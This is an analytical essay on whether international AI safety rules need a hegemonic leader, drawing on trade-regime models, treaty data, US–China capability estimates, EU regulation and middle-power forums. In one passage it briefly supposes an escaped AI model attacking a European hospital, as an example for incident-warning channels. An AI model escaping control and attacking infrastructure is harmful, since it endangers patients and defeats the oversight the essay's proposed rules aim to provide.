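Britain convened the first AI summit, and the United States hosted the launch of the network of AI safety institutes, but neither then supplied binding rules. Whether such rules need a leader to begin is a separate question from whether they need one to last. Kindleberger thought stability required a leader throughout, while Keohane thought rules could outlive the hegemon that set them up. Recent work by economists makes it easier to compare the two views, at least for trade.

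### A model in which the lead changes hands

*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) models a world in which the largest economy alone decides how everyone trades. It can choose rules, such as nondiscrimination and balanced concessions, or power, which means using its size to get better terms from each partner.

Each period goes as follows:

1. Chance determines which country leads, and whether it is a hegemon or merely dominant.
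2. The leading country inherits either rules or power from the period before.
3. It keeps what it inherited or switches. Only a switch from power to rules costs anything, because the country has to design institutions and persuade others to join.
4. Every country gets its payoff, and the next period begins.

The lead changes gradually. A hegemon becomes merely dominant before another country can overtake it. A dominant country can stay dominant, grow into a hegemon or lose the lead to another dominant country.

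Carvalho and colleagues assume that, in the short run, a hegemon prefers rules and a dominant country prefers power. The bicycle trade shows why this might be. Suppose country B's bicycle makers build factories to supply country A. Once they have spent the money, A can threaten to tax their bicycles unless B makes more concessions on wine. If A is a hegemon, it can demand so much that B would have been better off without the factories. B foresees this and doesn't trade, so A does better by committing to rules. If A is only dominant, its demands are mild enough that B still trades with it, so A gains by using its power.

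The paper illustrates this with two countries and the following payoffs in each period.

| Leading country | Under rules | Under power |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemon | 1 for each country | 0 for each country |
| Dominant | 1 for each country | 1.1 for the leading country, 0.8 for the other |

### Keeping rules that one would not create

In this model, a dominant country that inherits power never creates rules. If dominant countries always created them, each would do better to wait. It could enjoy its power now and leave the task to the next dominant country if it lost the lead, or create the rules itself if it became a hegemon. So only a hegemon can restore rules, however easy they are to create and however much the world as a whole would gain.

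A dominant country that inherits rules is in a different position. In the example, it gains 0.1 by breaking them. But it has a 45% chance of losing the lead in the next period, when the other country would use power against it and cost it 0.2. It also has a 45% chance of becoming a hegemon, which would have to pay to restore the rules. Suppose that restoring them costs 0.5 and that a point in the next period is worth 0.9 now. The expected loss in the next period is then

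0.9 × (0.45 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.5) = 0.28,

so the country keeps the rules. If it valued the next period's points at only 0.3, the loss would be 0.09 and it would break them.

The cost of creating rules matters in both directions:

- If rules cost nothing to restore, the expected loss above falls to 0.08, and the dominant country breaks them. Hegemons then create rules and dominant countries abandon them, again and again.
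- If rules cost too much, not even a hegemon creates them. In the example, a hegemon that thought only of the present would pay up to 1 point, and a patient one would pay more.
- If the cost is moderate, rules can last, provided that countries are patient and the lead changes hands often enough.

The table shows how much turnover matters. It uses the same example, with a cost of 0.5, and splits the remaining chance equally between losing the lead and becoming a hegemon.

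| Chance of staying dominant | Gain now from breaking the rules | Expected loss in the next period | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.28 | Keep them |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.13 | Keep them |
| 85% | 0.10 | 0.05 | Break them |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.003 | Break them |

Counting later periods as well doesn't change any of these choices. Carvalho and colleagues found that at 99% lasting rules become almost impossible, even for very patient countries, but that rules can survive when hegemons rarely appear, as long as the lead changes hands often.

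Under some conditions, no country would find it worthwhile to create rules, but every leading country would keep them if it inherited them. In that case, rules could begin only through an exceptional event, such as a moment of cooperation after a world war.

Other countries can also make concessions to get a reluctant leading country to keep the rules, which Carvalho and colleagues call "rules-lite". In their example, giving the leading country a payoff of 1.05 leaves the other country with 0.9. Giving it 1.1 leaves the other with 0.8, which is no better than what the other gets in a system based on power. Carvalho and colleagues advise conceding the least that will keep the leading country in. The alternative is to carry on without it. That removes its temptation to exploit the others, but they lose the gains from trading with it.

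### What follows from the assumptions

Carvalho and colleagues' result that hegemons create rules depends on the assumption that hegemons prefer rules in the short run. Without that assumption, they acknowledge, rules would never arise in their model. They defend it partly by pointing to Britain in the mid-nineteenth century and the United States after 1945, so those two cases can't also serve as independent tests. The result that dominant countries never create rules likewise depends on the assumption that those countries prefer power.

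The claim that rules can outlast a hegemon is stronger. Even if each leading country would gain from using its power today, it may keep the rules it inherited because they would protect it after it loses the lead. This supports Keohane's conclusion, but he stressed what institutions do for their members, whereas the dominant country in this model mainly fears what its successor might do.

### Two large leaders or several small ones

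Carvalho and colleagues also considered a period in which two dominant countries lead together. Each chooses between rules and power without knowing the other's choice, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

Rules that need both countries' support can last, because a country that breaks them loses the whole system. They fail if the immediate gain from exploiting the other country is large enough. Rules that either country could sustain alone are less secure. Each would rather leave the work to the other, so there is always some chance that both abandon the rules at once.

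Several small countries in charge do better in the model, even though they all have to agree. A small country can't shift world prices in its favour, so it has little to gain by breaking the rules. This result follows largely from the payoffs assumed in the model, but it casts some doubt on the common view that the WTO is stuck because it has too many members. The rivalry between its two largest members may be the bigger obstacle.

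However, the small countries should not be too ready to repair the rules. If a dominant country expected them to restore the rules later at their own expense, it would have less reason to keep the rules now.

### Two centuries of treaties

*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason why a hegemon might spread common rules. Trade costs less between countries with similar policies, and a very large country is an attractive trading partner. Some countries therefore move towards its policies even if nobody forces them, which gives others more reason to follow. Countries whose own preferences are furthest from the hegemon's can end up worse off.

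To test this, Broner and colleagues collected 76,849 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020. They measured power with an index that divides 100 points among the world's countries, using 21 indicators of military strength, population, economy, technology and diplomacy. Any country with more than 10 points counted as a hegemon, so there could be several at once. They also used an alternative definition from historians, which counts only Britain until the 1910s and only the United States from the 1940s.

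They then compared countries' shares of the treaties signed in each decade, allowing for population, exports, worldwide changes over time and lasting differences between countries. A hegemon's share was about 5 percentage points higher by the index and nearly 8 points higher by the historical list. These differences are large, since even the greatest powers sign only 10–25% of a decade's treaties.

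Powerful countries sign more treaties, but the result does not show that their power is the cause. A country may also become powerful because many others want agreements with it. The index includes diplomatic networks, which probably grow along with treaty-making. Broner and colleagues give a similar warning about their finding that countries trade more when they have more treaties with each other.

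A further difficulty in judging whether rules need a leader is that a hegemon's share of treaties could rise from 10% to 15% while the world signed no more treaties than before. The count also gives a loan agreement between two countries the same weight as GATT, and lending and finance are the largest category, at 21% of the treaties.

The treaty totals fit the theory only in part. Governments signed fewer than five treaties a year before 1815 and about 80 a year in the 1870s, when Britain led. But the number rose to almost 200 a year before the First World War, by which time Britain had lost most of its lead. Treaty-signing fell sharply after 2001, as China was rising. Treaties among three or more countries had already begun to decline by then, even though the American lead in the index had reached a record in the 1990s.

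### The historical cases

Trade history offers four main cases. Each has something for both sides.

| Case | Evidence that rules need a leader | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| British leadership, from 1846 | Britain opened its own market and in 1860 signed a treaty with France that included nondiscrimination. By 1865 Prussia and Italy had joined the network | Tariffs rose in much of Europe from the late 1870s, although Britain kept its own market largely open |
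| The 1930s | No country was clearly in charge, and barriers rose nearly everywhere | From 1934 the United States negotiated tariff cuts with about 20 countries, before it had its post-war dominance |
| The American-led order after 1947 | The United States produced over 45% of world output when GATT began | The war and fear of the Soviet Union also pushed governments to cooperate |
| Liberalisation after American weight fell | The United States still had the largest economy and kept starting new rounds | The Tokyo and Uruguay rounds cut tariffs further, and members founded the WTO |

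The last case should be the most informative because it separates keeping rules from creating them. According to Cohen's *A Really Big Question*, the American share of world output was well below its post-war peak by the mid-1970s. Governments still went on cutting tariffs for another two decades, so by this measure the rules outlasted American dominance.

But in moving from GATT to the WTO, members also created a much stronger system for settling disputes, which looks like setting up new rules. If the United States was dominant but not a hegemon by 1995, this contradicts the claim that only a hegemon creates rules. But on the index that Broner and colleagues use, it was more of a hegemon than ever, with about five times the power of the next country. Since the rules still had a hegemon behind them, the case offers little evidence about whether they could have lasted without one.

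More recent trade conflict fits the view that rules weaken after a hegemon declines. Carvalho and colleagues report that governments have introduced far more protectionist measures than liberalising ones since 2008, and that the gap has widened since 2017. By blocking appointments, the United States has kept the WTO's appeals body from hearing cases since 2019. But the trend towards protection remains when Carvalho and colleagues exclude the United States and China. Voters may have contributed to it, since in many rich countries they were already turning against open trade in the 1990s.

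Cohen concluded from the older debate that hegemony is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable world economy. Krasner's account of trade fitted only three of the six periods he examined between 1820 and the 1970s. The economist Barry Eichengreen compared three international monetary systems and found evidence on both sides. Cohen added that the debate had started from scholars' exaggerated view of America's decline.

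He wrote in 2008, before China became the second-largest economy, so his complaint about the premise is weaker today. His verdict on the theory still seems right. Leadership probably makes common rules more likely, but two centuries with only two widely accepted hegemons are too little evidence to conclude much more.

### How far ahead the United States is

Whether these results are relevant to AI depends partly on whether the United States is a hegemon in AI or merely dominant. In September, President Trump put the US lead over China at a year or more. He has also claimed a lead of ten years, according to Karem in *Trump has no idea what IA is or does*.

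Most outside estimates are lower. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, reported that Western experts generally put the leading American models about six months ahead. In January 2026, PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?* had collected several estimates:

- David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said three to six months in June 2025.
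- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said six months.
- Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expected a Chinese company to match a new leading American model within about six to 18 months.

A one-year gap is therefore within the range of informed estimates, though towards the upper end, and none of them supports a ten-year gap. They cover only released models, so the gap between unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

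Test scores also show an American lead. Banyan Hill's *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*, an investment newsletter, reports results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. After the company switched to harder questions that developers had not seen, the leading Claude model scored 58 and a recent Kimi model from China's Moonshot scored 46. According to the newsletter, this suggests that earlier tests had understated the gap. Converting the 12-point gap into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 46 on the same questions.

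The lead in chips is much larger. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips were weaker on average.

| Measure | United States | China | The United States looks |
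|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models | About six months ahead | About six months behind | Dominant |
| New AI computing power, 2022 to mid-2026 | About 72% | Less than 10% | Like a hegemon |
| Share of world output, 2023 | 26% | 17% | Dominant |

So far, the United States has added more than seven times as much new computing power as China, but its models are only about half a year ahead. Chinese developers have made do with less and found ways to use American chips. If new models come to depend more on computing power, the United States could become a hegemon in capability too.

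### What the model predicts for AI

If the United States is merely dominant, the model predicts that it won't take on the burden of creating common rules. It has refused to so far, though Trump's own view of regulation explains the refusal just as well. If a crisis produces rules anyway, the United States might keep them. With a lead of six months, it could reasonably fear that China will overtake it one day, and the rules would then protect it.

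That requires American leaders to believe the US could lose its lead. A government that expects one side to win for good, as Trump seems to, is close to the case in the bottom row of the turnover table, where the leading country breaks the rules.

If the United States were ten years ahead, it would be a hegemon and would gain by creating rules, so this model would predict the opposite of Trump's policy. Within the model, his larger claims about the lead therefore give him less reason to refuse rules.

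The United States and China might also count as two leaders. Carvalho and colleagues think the trading system may already have two. For AI, having two leaders would favour rules that collapse unless both take part, such as mutual limits on training, over a service that either could run alone, such as a public testing laboratory. But limits on training also offer the largest immediate gain to a country that cheats, and in the model, rules fail if that gain is large enough.

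### Why trade may be a poor guide

A hegemon in trade wants rules because other countries would otherwise be afraid to build their industries around its market. Similarly, a country might hesitate to run its hospitals on American AI models if Washington could cut off access in a dispute. An American government that wanted those customers would have a reason to promise them a steady supply, but it would not need to promise that its developers would test models for cyberattack skills. This theory may therefore predict rules about access better than rules about safety.

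The rest of the world is also less passive than in the model. The EU adopted binding duties on frontier developers without leading in AI models or chips. This shows that a state can start making rules without a hegemon's permission, although the EU's duties are not global rules.

The most important difference is probably how quickly AI rules go out of date. Carvalho and colleagues allow for a very small chance that rules break down in any period, for example because new technology has made them obsolete. The leading country must then take on the work of creating them again, which only a hegemon will do. Trade rules have lasted for decades with modest changes, but an AI rule based on a model's size or on a particular test might need replacing within a year or two. If replacing it takes nearly as much work as creating it did, AI rules would need a hegemon again and again. An easier way to update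 them, such as a vote of the members, would reduce that need.

### What would settle it

If the United States joined a binding agreement while its AI models were only months ahead and no disaster had forced it to, that would be the clearest evidence against the claim that a merely dominant country won't help create rules. Even a narrow duty to report incidents to China would count. Another refusal would be weaker evidence for the claim, which is only one of several explanations for a refusal.

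A much wider American lead would test the other half of the theory, that hegemons prefer common rules. If Chinese models fell several years behind and Washington still offered none, that assumption would look wrong for AI. To track the lead, researchers could give every new model the same unpublished questions and record how long each country took to match the other's best score.

Testing whether rules can last without a hegemon requires existing rules and a leader that is losing its place. The EU and American states have AI rules, but no international set is yet old enough to test. For now, older agreements on other technologies may be the best substitute. Researchers could study fields in which one country once set most of the standards, such as aviation and telecommunications, and check whether members kept the rules as that country's share of the field declined. They would also need to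 record how often the rules had to change, because the survival of a rule that hardly changes for 40 years is weak evidence that one needing yearly rewriting would last.

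## What a third bloc changes

As a leading country's share of an industry declines, another country may grow into a third bloc. In frontier AI, the main candidate is the EU. A third bloc could make common rules harder to reach by adding another set of barriers, or easier to reach if the two strongest blocs worried less about each other. It could also compete with them for members or write rules that their companies have to follow.

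### Why three trading blocs might be the worst number

The economist Paul Krugman argued in *Is Bilateralism Bad?* that the world could be worse off with three trading blocs than with any other number. He restated the model in *The Move Toward Free Trade Zones* (1991) and discussed how far to trust it.

The model's world consists of many small provinces, each making one product that no other province makes. The provinces form blocs of equal size. Each bloc trades freely inside its borders and charges outsiders whatever tariff is best for its own people, taking the other blocs' tariffs as given. Three quantities then determine the tariff *t*:

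- *B* is the number of blocs.
- *σ* measures how readily shoppers switch between products when prices change.
- *s* is the share of the rest of the world's income that goes on one bloc's exports.

The tariff and the export share depend on each other:

*t* = 1/[(*σ* − 1)(1 − *s*)]

*s* = 1/[(1 + *t*)^*σ* + *B* − 1]

A bloc that supplies more of what others buy can charge a higher tariff, because others find it harder to do without its products. Solving the equations for *σ* = 4 gives the results below, where welfare under global free trade is 100.

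| Number of blocs | Tariff each bloc charges | World welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100 |
| 2 | 42% | 95.0 |
| 3 | 40% | 94.6 |
| 4 | 39% | 94.9 |
| 10 | 36% | 97.1 |

Krugman tried values of 2, 4 and 10 for *σ*, and three blocs came out worst each time. Tariffs do harm in this model by making people buy too many products from their own bloc and too few from outside. Half of the world's products are foreign and bear a tariff when there are two blocs, and two thirds do when there are three. With ten blocs, nine tenths of products bear the same tariff, so people have few untaxed products to switch to and the tariff changes their choices less.

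Two blocs and three differ by less than half a point, while three blocs and free trade differ by more than five. So even in this model, the number of blocs matters much less than whether they cooperate.

Krugman was more worried about countries that belong to no bloc. In his example, three large blocs each import goods worth 10% of their output and raise their tariffs from 10% to 30%. Each bloc loses about 0.4% of its output, which free trade inside the bloc could easily make up for. But a small country that sells them 15% of its output might have to cut its prices by nearly the whole tariff increase. That would cost it almost 3% of its income, with no offsetting gain.

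### Distance and cooperation

The model leaves out distance. Krugman pointed out that this matters if neighbours form the blocs. Suppose six countries lie in pairs on three continents, and shipping between continents is so expensive that most trade is between neighbours anyway. Three continental blocs would then free most of the world's trade.

Frankel, Stein and Wei (1998), in *Continental Trading Blocs*, looked at the cases in between. They kept tariffs on outsiders at 30% and modelled the cost of shipping between continents as a share of the goods lost on the way. Continental blocs raised welfare only if that share was above 18.6%. They estimated the real share at roughly 15%, which would make such blocs slightly harmful, but they did not claim the estimate was precise. They also found that partly cutting tariffs between neighbours was usually better than abolishing them.

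Nitsch (1996) reported in *Do Three Trade Blocs Minimize World Welfare?* that the three-bloc result disappears once the model includes transport costs. Commenting on the paper by Frankel and colleagues, Krugman called his original model "almost tongue-in-cheek" and objected that they treated countries as equal in size. He estimated that the world economy was so unequal that it amounted to fewer than ten countries of equal size.

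Another criticism is that the blocs in the model cooperate far less than rich countries seem to. Krugman noted that his model predicts much higher tariffs than these countries charge. Baldwin (2008), in *Big-Think Regionalism*, added that most rich countries have promised in the WTO to keep their tariffs close to zero and rarely break those promises.

Some economists have therefore asked whether blocs make cooperation easier or harder to sustain. When countries form a bloc, they usually trade less with outsiders. They then have less to gain by raising tariffs on outsiders, but also less to lose if the outsiders retaliate. Cooperation becomes easier if the first effect is larger, and harder if the second is.

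Baldwin thinks this work overlooks what matters in trade. Governments publish their tariffs, so cheating is soon noticed. They can also punish a cheat by withdrawing military or financial support, which may hurt more than a tariff. His point about punishment also applies to AI, but cheating is harder to detect there because a skipped safety test can stay hidden for months.

The blocs in AI are also very unequal. Bond and Syropoulos, in *The size of trading blocs*, found that when all blocs grow together, their market power may rise or fall. But when one bloc becomes much larger than the others, its power grows and its members can be better off than under global free trade. The American position in computing power seems closer to this case than to Krugman's equal blocs.

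### Three sets of tests

A bloc can use a testing rule much as it uses a tariff, by making foreign models more expensive or slower to approve than its own. But a government can return tariff revenue to its citizens, while the time specialists spend repeating a test is lost. Suppose each bloc requires its own $2 million test. A developer that sells everywhere pays $2 million if there is one bloc, $6 million if there are three and $20 million if there are ten. Ten small blocs do fairly well in Krugman's model, but they would waste the most on testing.

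Repeating a test can be useful, because a second team may find a danger that the first one missed. As a sensible compromise, the blocs could accept each other's routine tests and repeat only those for the most serious dangers. Developers outside all three blocs would gain most from this, since they have no home market large enough to cover the cost of three sets of tests.

Researchers could check whether blocs were using tests as barriers by comparing how long each bloc took to approve domestic and foreign models of similar ability. If foreign models waited longer, and the gap grew as a bloc took in more members, that would support Krugman's concern. Researchers would also have to check whether the foreign models had more safety problems.

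### Why a third rival may make a deal easier

States worry about relative gains when they judge an agreement partly by how much their rivals get from it. The United States might refuse an agreement that made it safer if China gained more. Snidal argued in 1991 that this fear is a serious obstacle when there are only two states, but matters less as the number of states grows.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state's result is

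own gain − *r* × average gain of its rivals,

where *r* shows how much it minds other states' gains. Let *r* be 0.8. The United States and China could exchange some safety research, which would give the United States 3 points and China 5.

If the two are each other's only rivals, the United States gets 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1 and refuses. If the EU is an equal rival of both, but takes no part in the exchange and gains nothing, the average gain of America's rivals falls to 2.5.

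| | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | −1.0 | +2.6 | not a rival |
| Three rivals, with the EU left out | +1.0 | +3.8 | −3.2 |

The United States now accepts the same exchange because it gets ahead of the EU while falling behind China. The EU, which has lost ground to both, has a strong reason to seek an agreement of its own. An agreement with the United States that gave each of them 3 more points would raise the EU's result from −3.2 to −1.4 and the American result from 1 to 2.8.

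The contrast is sharper if states care only about their relative position (*r* = 1). With two states, one's relative gain is the other's loss, so no agreement can benefit both. With three, if two gain 4 points each and the third gains nothing, the two each end up 2 points ahead of the average of the other states, while the third ends up 4 behind.

Snidal also thought that relative gains matter less when states have no strong temptation to cheat. The size of the imbalance matters as well. If the United States and China each gained 3 points from warning each other of incidents, the United States would still come out 0.6 ahead even without a third rival. This may help explain why the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel before agreeing on anything more demanding.

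### When one rival matters more than the other

Mosher (2003) disputed Snidal's conclusion in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, arguing that this kind of analysis relies on two inaccurate implicit assumptions. For frontier AI, the weakest assumption in the example above seems to be that the United States minds European and Chinese gains equally.

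Suppose 90% of the United States' concern is about China and 10% is about the EU. The exchange with China is then worth 3 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 5 = −0.6, and the United States refuses again. It accepts only if China accounts for at most 75% of its concern. American officials talk about a race with China and hardly ever about one with Europe, so the EU probably does little at present to make an American agreement with China easier.

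That could change if European developers caught up, or if another country did. If Snidal's argument is right, the United States would then become more willing to make agreements with China on the same subjects and terms as before. A change in American policy would be better evidence for it if the change followed a new rival's progress rather than a change of president or a serious accident. Snidal accepted that relative gains could still influence who cooperates with whom when a few states matter most, which describes frontier AI fairly well.

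### Two powers competing for everyone else

The United States and China also compete for influence over other countries. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this competition. Each power makes an input, such as chips, which both use to make a finished product, such as AI. They sell the finished product to two kinds of smaller country. Allies can use only one power's product, while "boundary countries" use both.

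The game has three stages:

1. Each power decides whether to tax, restrict or subsidise sales of its inputs to the other.
2. Each threatens to cut smaller countries off from its product unless they meet its demands. It may want money, political concessions or a promise to buy less from its rival.
3. The countries that accept the demands buy the products, and everyone produces and consumes.

A power can demand no more from a country than the country would lose without that power's product, so the power's influence depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose a boundary country gains 10 points from using both American and Chinese AI.

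| Situation | Gain from both | From US AI only | From Chinese AI only | Most the US can demand | Most China can demand | Country keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two are close substitutes | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| US chip controls weaken Chinese AI | 9 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| The two meet separate needs | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If only American AI existed and the country gained 8 points from it, the United States could demand all 8. The country therefore benefits a great deal from a Chinese substitute, even if it also keeps using American AI.

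The second row shows why the United States might restrict chip sales that earn it money. With the controls, the most it can demand rises from 2 points to 5, so they are worthwhile if the lost sales are worth less than 3 points to it. Clayton and colleagues call this policy containment, and expect it when the two powers' products are close substitutes. When the products meet separate needs, weakening the rival brings little extra influence, so each power concentrates on earning money from trade. A power may even encourage boundary countries to buy from its rival, because the rival will then buy more inputs from it.

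Containment isn't always bad for boundary countries. If Washington asks one of them to buy less Chinese AI and Beijing asks it to buy less American AI, the demands partly cancel. Each power may also make its own product more attractive to gain influence. When the powers accommodate each other, their demands can add up instead, as in the last row.

Competition between similar suppliers protects a country from unfair demands, but it also lets the country turn down AI rules that would make others safer. Suppose Washington demands that the country adopt a strict testing rule that would lose it 4 points. In the first row, the country can refuse because it would lose only 2 points without American AI, but in the second row it has to accept.

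The EU doesn't fit either group of smaller countries in the model, because it is large enough to make its own demands. It could also become a third supplier. If a country gained 10 points from any two suppliers and 10.5 from all three, no supplier could demand more than half a point from that country. A strong European developer would therefore give smaller countries more freedom, whether or not Brussels used it to promote European rules.

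### China's new organisation

In July 2026, China turned its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization into an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC (2026) reported that 29 countries, including China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the founding agreement.

Its founding agreement aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, but those aims alone don't give it the power to test a model or punish a member. The six founders that KBC names don't include the United States or any EU country, and only China has leading frontier developers. An agreement among the founders might spread skills and computing power widely, but its effect on frontier safety would depend mostly on what China required of its own companies.

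UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the opening and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping announced in 2023. He also warned that a handful of countries could not govern AI. The 29 founders are about 15% of the UN's members, so the organisation is itself a partial agreement, though China presents it as a step towards global rules.

### American technology partnerships

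The United States has mostly offered partners a place in its supply chain. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership covering the materials, chips and infrastructure that AI depends on. Its first members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and India joined in February 2026. A 2025 executive order had already set up a programme to sell other countries packages of American chips, models and applications. In November 2026 the United States issued a declaration with nine other countries, which drew the Chinese complaint about closed circles.

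These partnerships give members something they would lose by leaving, which the domino theory requires. But they mainly concern who supplies AI and who is kept from controlling the supply, not how developers test it. Washington could add a testing rule as a condition of membership, as Belfield proposed for chips.

Indonesia now has reasons to stay on good terms with both China and the United States. It helped to found the Chinese organisation in July, and in November the United States included it among the countries that need licences for advanced chips. The timing doesn't prove that the first event led to the second, since the American rule also covers four other countries.

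Researchers could test Clayton and colleagues' model on such countries by recording what Washington and Beijing each offered and demanded before and after a Chinese AI system matched the best American one. If American terms soon improved for countries that could use either system, but not for close allies that could use only one, the likely reason would be the availability of a second supplier.

### The EU as a rule-maker

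The EU can influence developers without being invited to any negotiation. A company that earns $5 billion a year in Europe would probably comply with the AI Act if doing so cost $1 billion. If compliance cost $6 billion, the company would do better to leave or sell Europeans a different model.

So far, Europe's market has been valuable enough to persuade most of the leading American developers to cooperate, but not to make every company sell there. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out a way to meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A year earlier, Meta had said it would withhold some models from Europe because it found the regulatory situation too unpredictable.

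A developer might also follow European rules only in Europe. It could run an extra test on the version it sells there, or release that version later. The EU has more influence over what happens before a model is finished. A developer that trains one model for the whole world can't easily secure its data centres only for European customers. European rules on security during training could therefore protect people elsewhere, even if other governments never adopted them.

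Researchers could measure this influence by comparing what developers do for models they sell in Europe with what they do for models sold only elsewhere. If a company ran the same tests on both, researchers would still need to find out whether it started doing so because of the EU, its own policy or a Californian law.

### American pressure on Brussels

Washington can pressure the EU even when American companies are willing to comply. In August 2025, President Trump threatened extra tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory toward American technology companies. That December, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies, including the leading French AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU continued such policies.

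Such threats can make enforcement a net loss for the EU. Suppose the Commission expects the EU to gain 5 points from restricting an unsafe American model. If American tariffs would then reduce that payoff by 8 points, the EU would lose 3 overall, however strong the Commission's legal powers are. The Commission would act only if it could credibly threaten the United States with a loss large enough to prevent the tariffs.

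The EU has some means of doing this. A law that took effect in 2023 lets it restrict trade, investment and services in response to economic coercion. The EU could also restrict exports of ASML's machines, but that would hurt the Netherlands and could disrupt Europe's own chip supplies, so it would need to be very sure of its case. Its member states would also have to stay united even though some would lose more than others.

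The clearest test of whether European market access can substitute for a leader will come if the Commission restricts a leading American model, or fines its developer, over a safety failure. If Washington retaliated and the Commission kept its decision, market access would look like a substitute for a leader on that rule. If the Commission withdrew the decision without a change in the model, the EU's power would be much weaker than its law suggests. A long period without fines would be weaker evidence, since companies might be complying or the Commission might be avoiding a fight.

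### Countries with ties to both sides

A third bloc can also act as a go-between, which requires knowledge of both sides. Some European countries have that knowledge in AI research. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined almost two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. For each pair of countries, they compared the number of joint papers and citations with the number expected if links were random, given each country's overall activity.

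The United States and China worked together less than expected, and the gap widened over time. Among the 30 countries that published most, several patterns stood out:

- **Britain and Germany** moved closer to the United States and away from China.
- **France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel** moved closer to both.
- **India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan** moved closer to China and away from the United States.

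Gallo and colleagues think the EU is well placed to connect the US and China, but they also found that the largest EU research countries were moving apart. Researchers in France and Germany have different foreign ties, even if the two countries vote for the same AI law.

Research links are a poor guide to political loyalty. South Korea and Taiwan are on the list of countries moving towards China, yet both depend on the United States for their defence. The data on AI papers also ends in 2021, before the US chip controls of 2022 and the release of ChatGPT. The findings show which countries have had the contacts to act as go-betweens, but not which governments would now trust them.

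### Middle powers and regional forums

Middle powers have some influence but lack the resources of the strongest states. Some of them want a larger role in making AI rules than carrying messages between Washington and Beijing. In September, more than 20 leaders called for binding safety measures without the US or China, although their call could not bind developers in those two countries.

Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that policymakers who concentrate on the US and China overlook how much other countries already agree. He and his colleagues at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, covering a decade. The bodies shared similar aims, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection and cooperation on security, and disagreed mainly about methods. The researchers had expected them to split along political lines.

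Their approaches to transparency show the difference:

| Body | How it tries to make AI decisions open to challenge |
|---|---|
| APEC | Officials review the use of AI before it begins and keep the final say |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | People must learn when AI affects a decision about them |
| African Union | Explanations must make sense in the local culture |
| G20 | Members follow shared principles and can recognise each other's rules |

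Turbov argues that governments should accept different methods that protect people equally well. He also thinks states gain influence by hosting discussions. ASEAN, for example, works with the United States on technical standards, discusses China's governance initiative with Beijing and cooperates with India on infrastructure, without having to choose among them.

His evidence is stronger on what governments say they want than on what they will do. Two governments can both promise accountability while one of them never checks a company's records. The shared aims are also fairly distant from frontier risks. Whether a patient learns about an AI decision from a letter or an official may not matter much, but it matters a lot whether two tests are equally good at detecting that a model can break into a power station. Governments could check whether their tests are equivalent by running both on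 the same set of models, including some with known dangerous abilities, and seeing whether both detect those abilities.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for practical work by smaller states, which made a test ban much easier to check but could not make the largest powers accept one. In 1976, Sweden persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to set up a group of seismologists to study how to detect secret nuclear tests. The group tried out international monitoring networks while the United States and the Soviet Union were still testing, and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests drew on its work. The United States and China signed that treaty but never ratified it, and it has still not entered into force.

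A group of European, Canadian and Japanese specialists could develop a way to compare AI models' test results without revealing the models' weights. The United States and China could then use a method that neither had designed. Developing it would be useful even before the two countries agreed on limits, because it would be ready if an accident made them want an agreement quickly.

### Europe and the US-China talks

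The EU is not part of the dialogue between the US and China, so the two governments might settle questions that affect Europe without considering it. For example, their incident channel would not require either of them to warn the EU, even if an escaped model were attacking a European hospital.

The EU is in a stronger position than Australia was after the Medicare break-in because it already has a reporting duty in the AI Act. It could share its experience with that duty while the US and China work out what their own channel should cover, which would make it easier for all three to exchange warnings later.

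A third participant would create some problems. Each side would have to trust another government with sensitive information, and China might see the EU as an American ally. The EU might also ask to include subjects such as copyright or human rights, which would slow a narrow agreement on incidents. The EU would probably do better to ask for copies of warnings that concern Europe than for a full seat in every discussion.

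### Large blocs and small leaders

Krugman's three blocs are large, so his result doesn't contradict the finding by Carvalho and colleagues that several small countries in charge do better than two dominant ones. When *σ* = 4, welfare is 94.6 with three blocs and 97.1 with ten, so many small participants also do better than a few large ones in his model.

The reasons differ, though. In Krugman's model, small blocs still charge a tariff of more than 30%, but it does less damage because it applies to nearly everything people buy. In the model by Carvalho and colleagues, small countries do well because they have little reason to break the rules. Krugman's blocs have no rules to break. If they agreed to abolish their tariffs, welfare would be 100 whether there were two, three or ten of them.

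The effect of adding the EU depends on what it could gain by acting alone. The EU is a large buyer of AI, so it could use its market to favour European companies or make foreign ones pay for repeated tests. It would give up little by accepting limits on training, because it is only a small developer of frontier models. The EU is therefore more likely to help with common safety limits than with common terms of market access, where it has more reason to bargain for itself.

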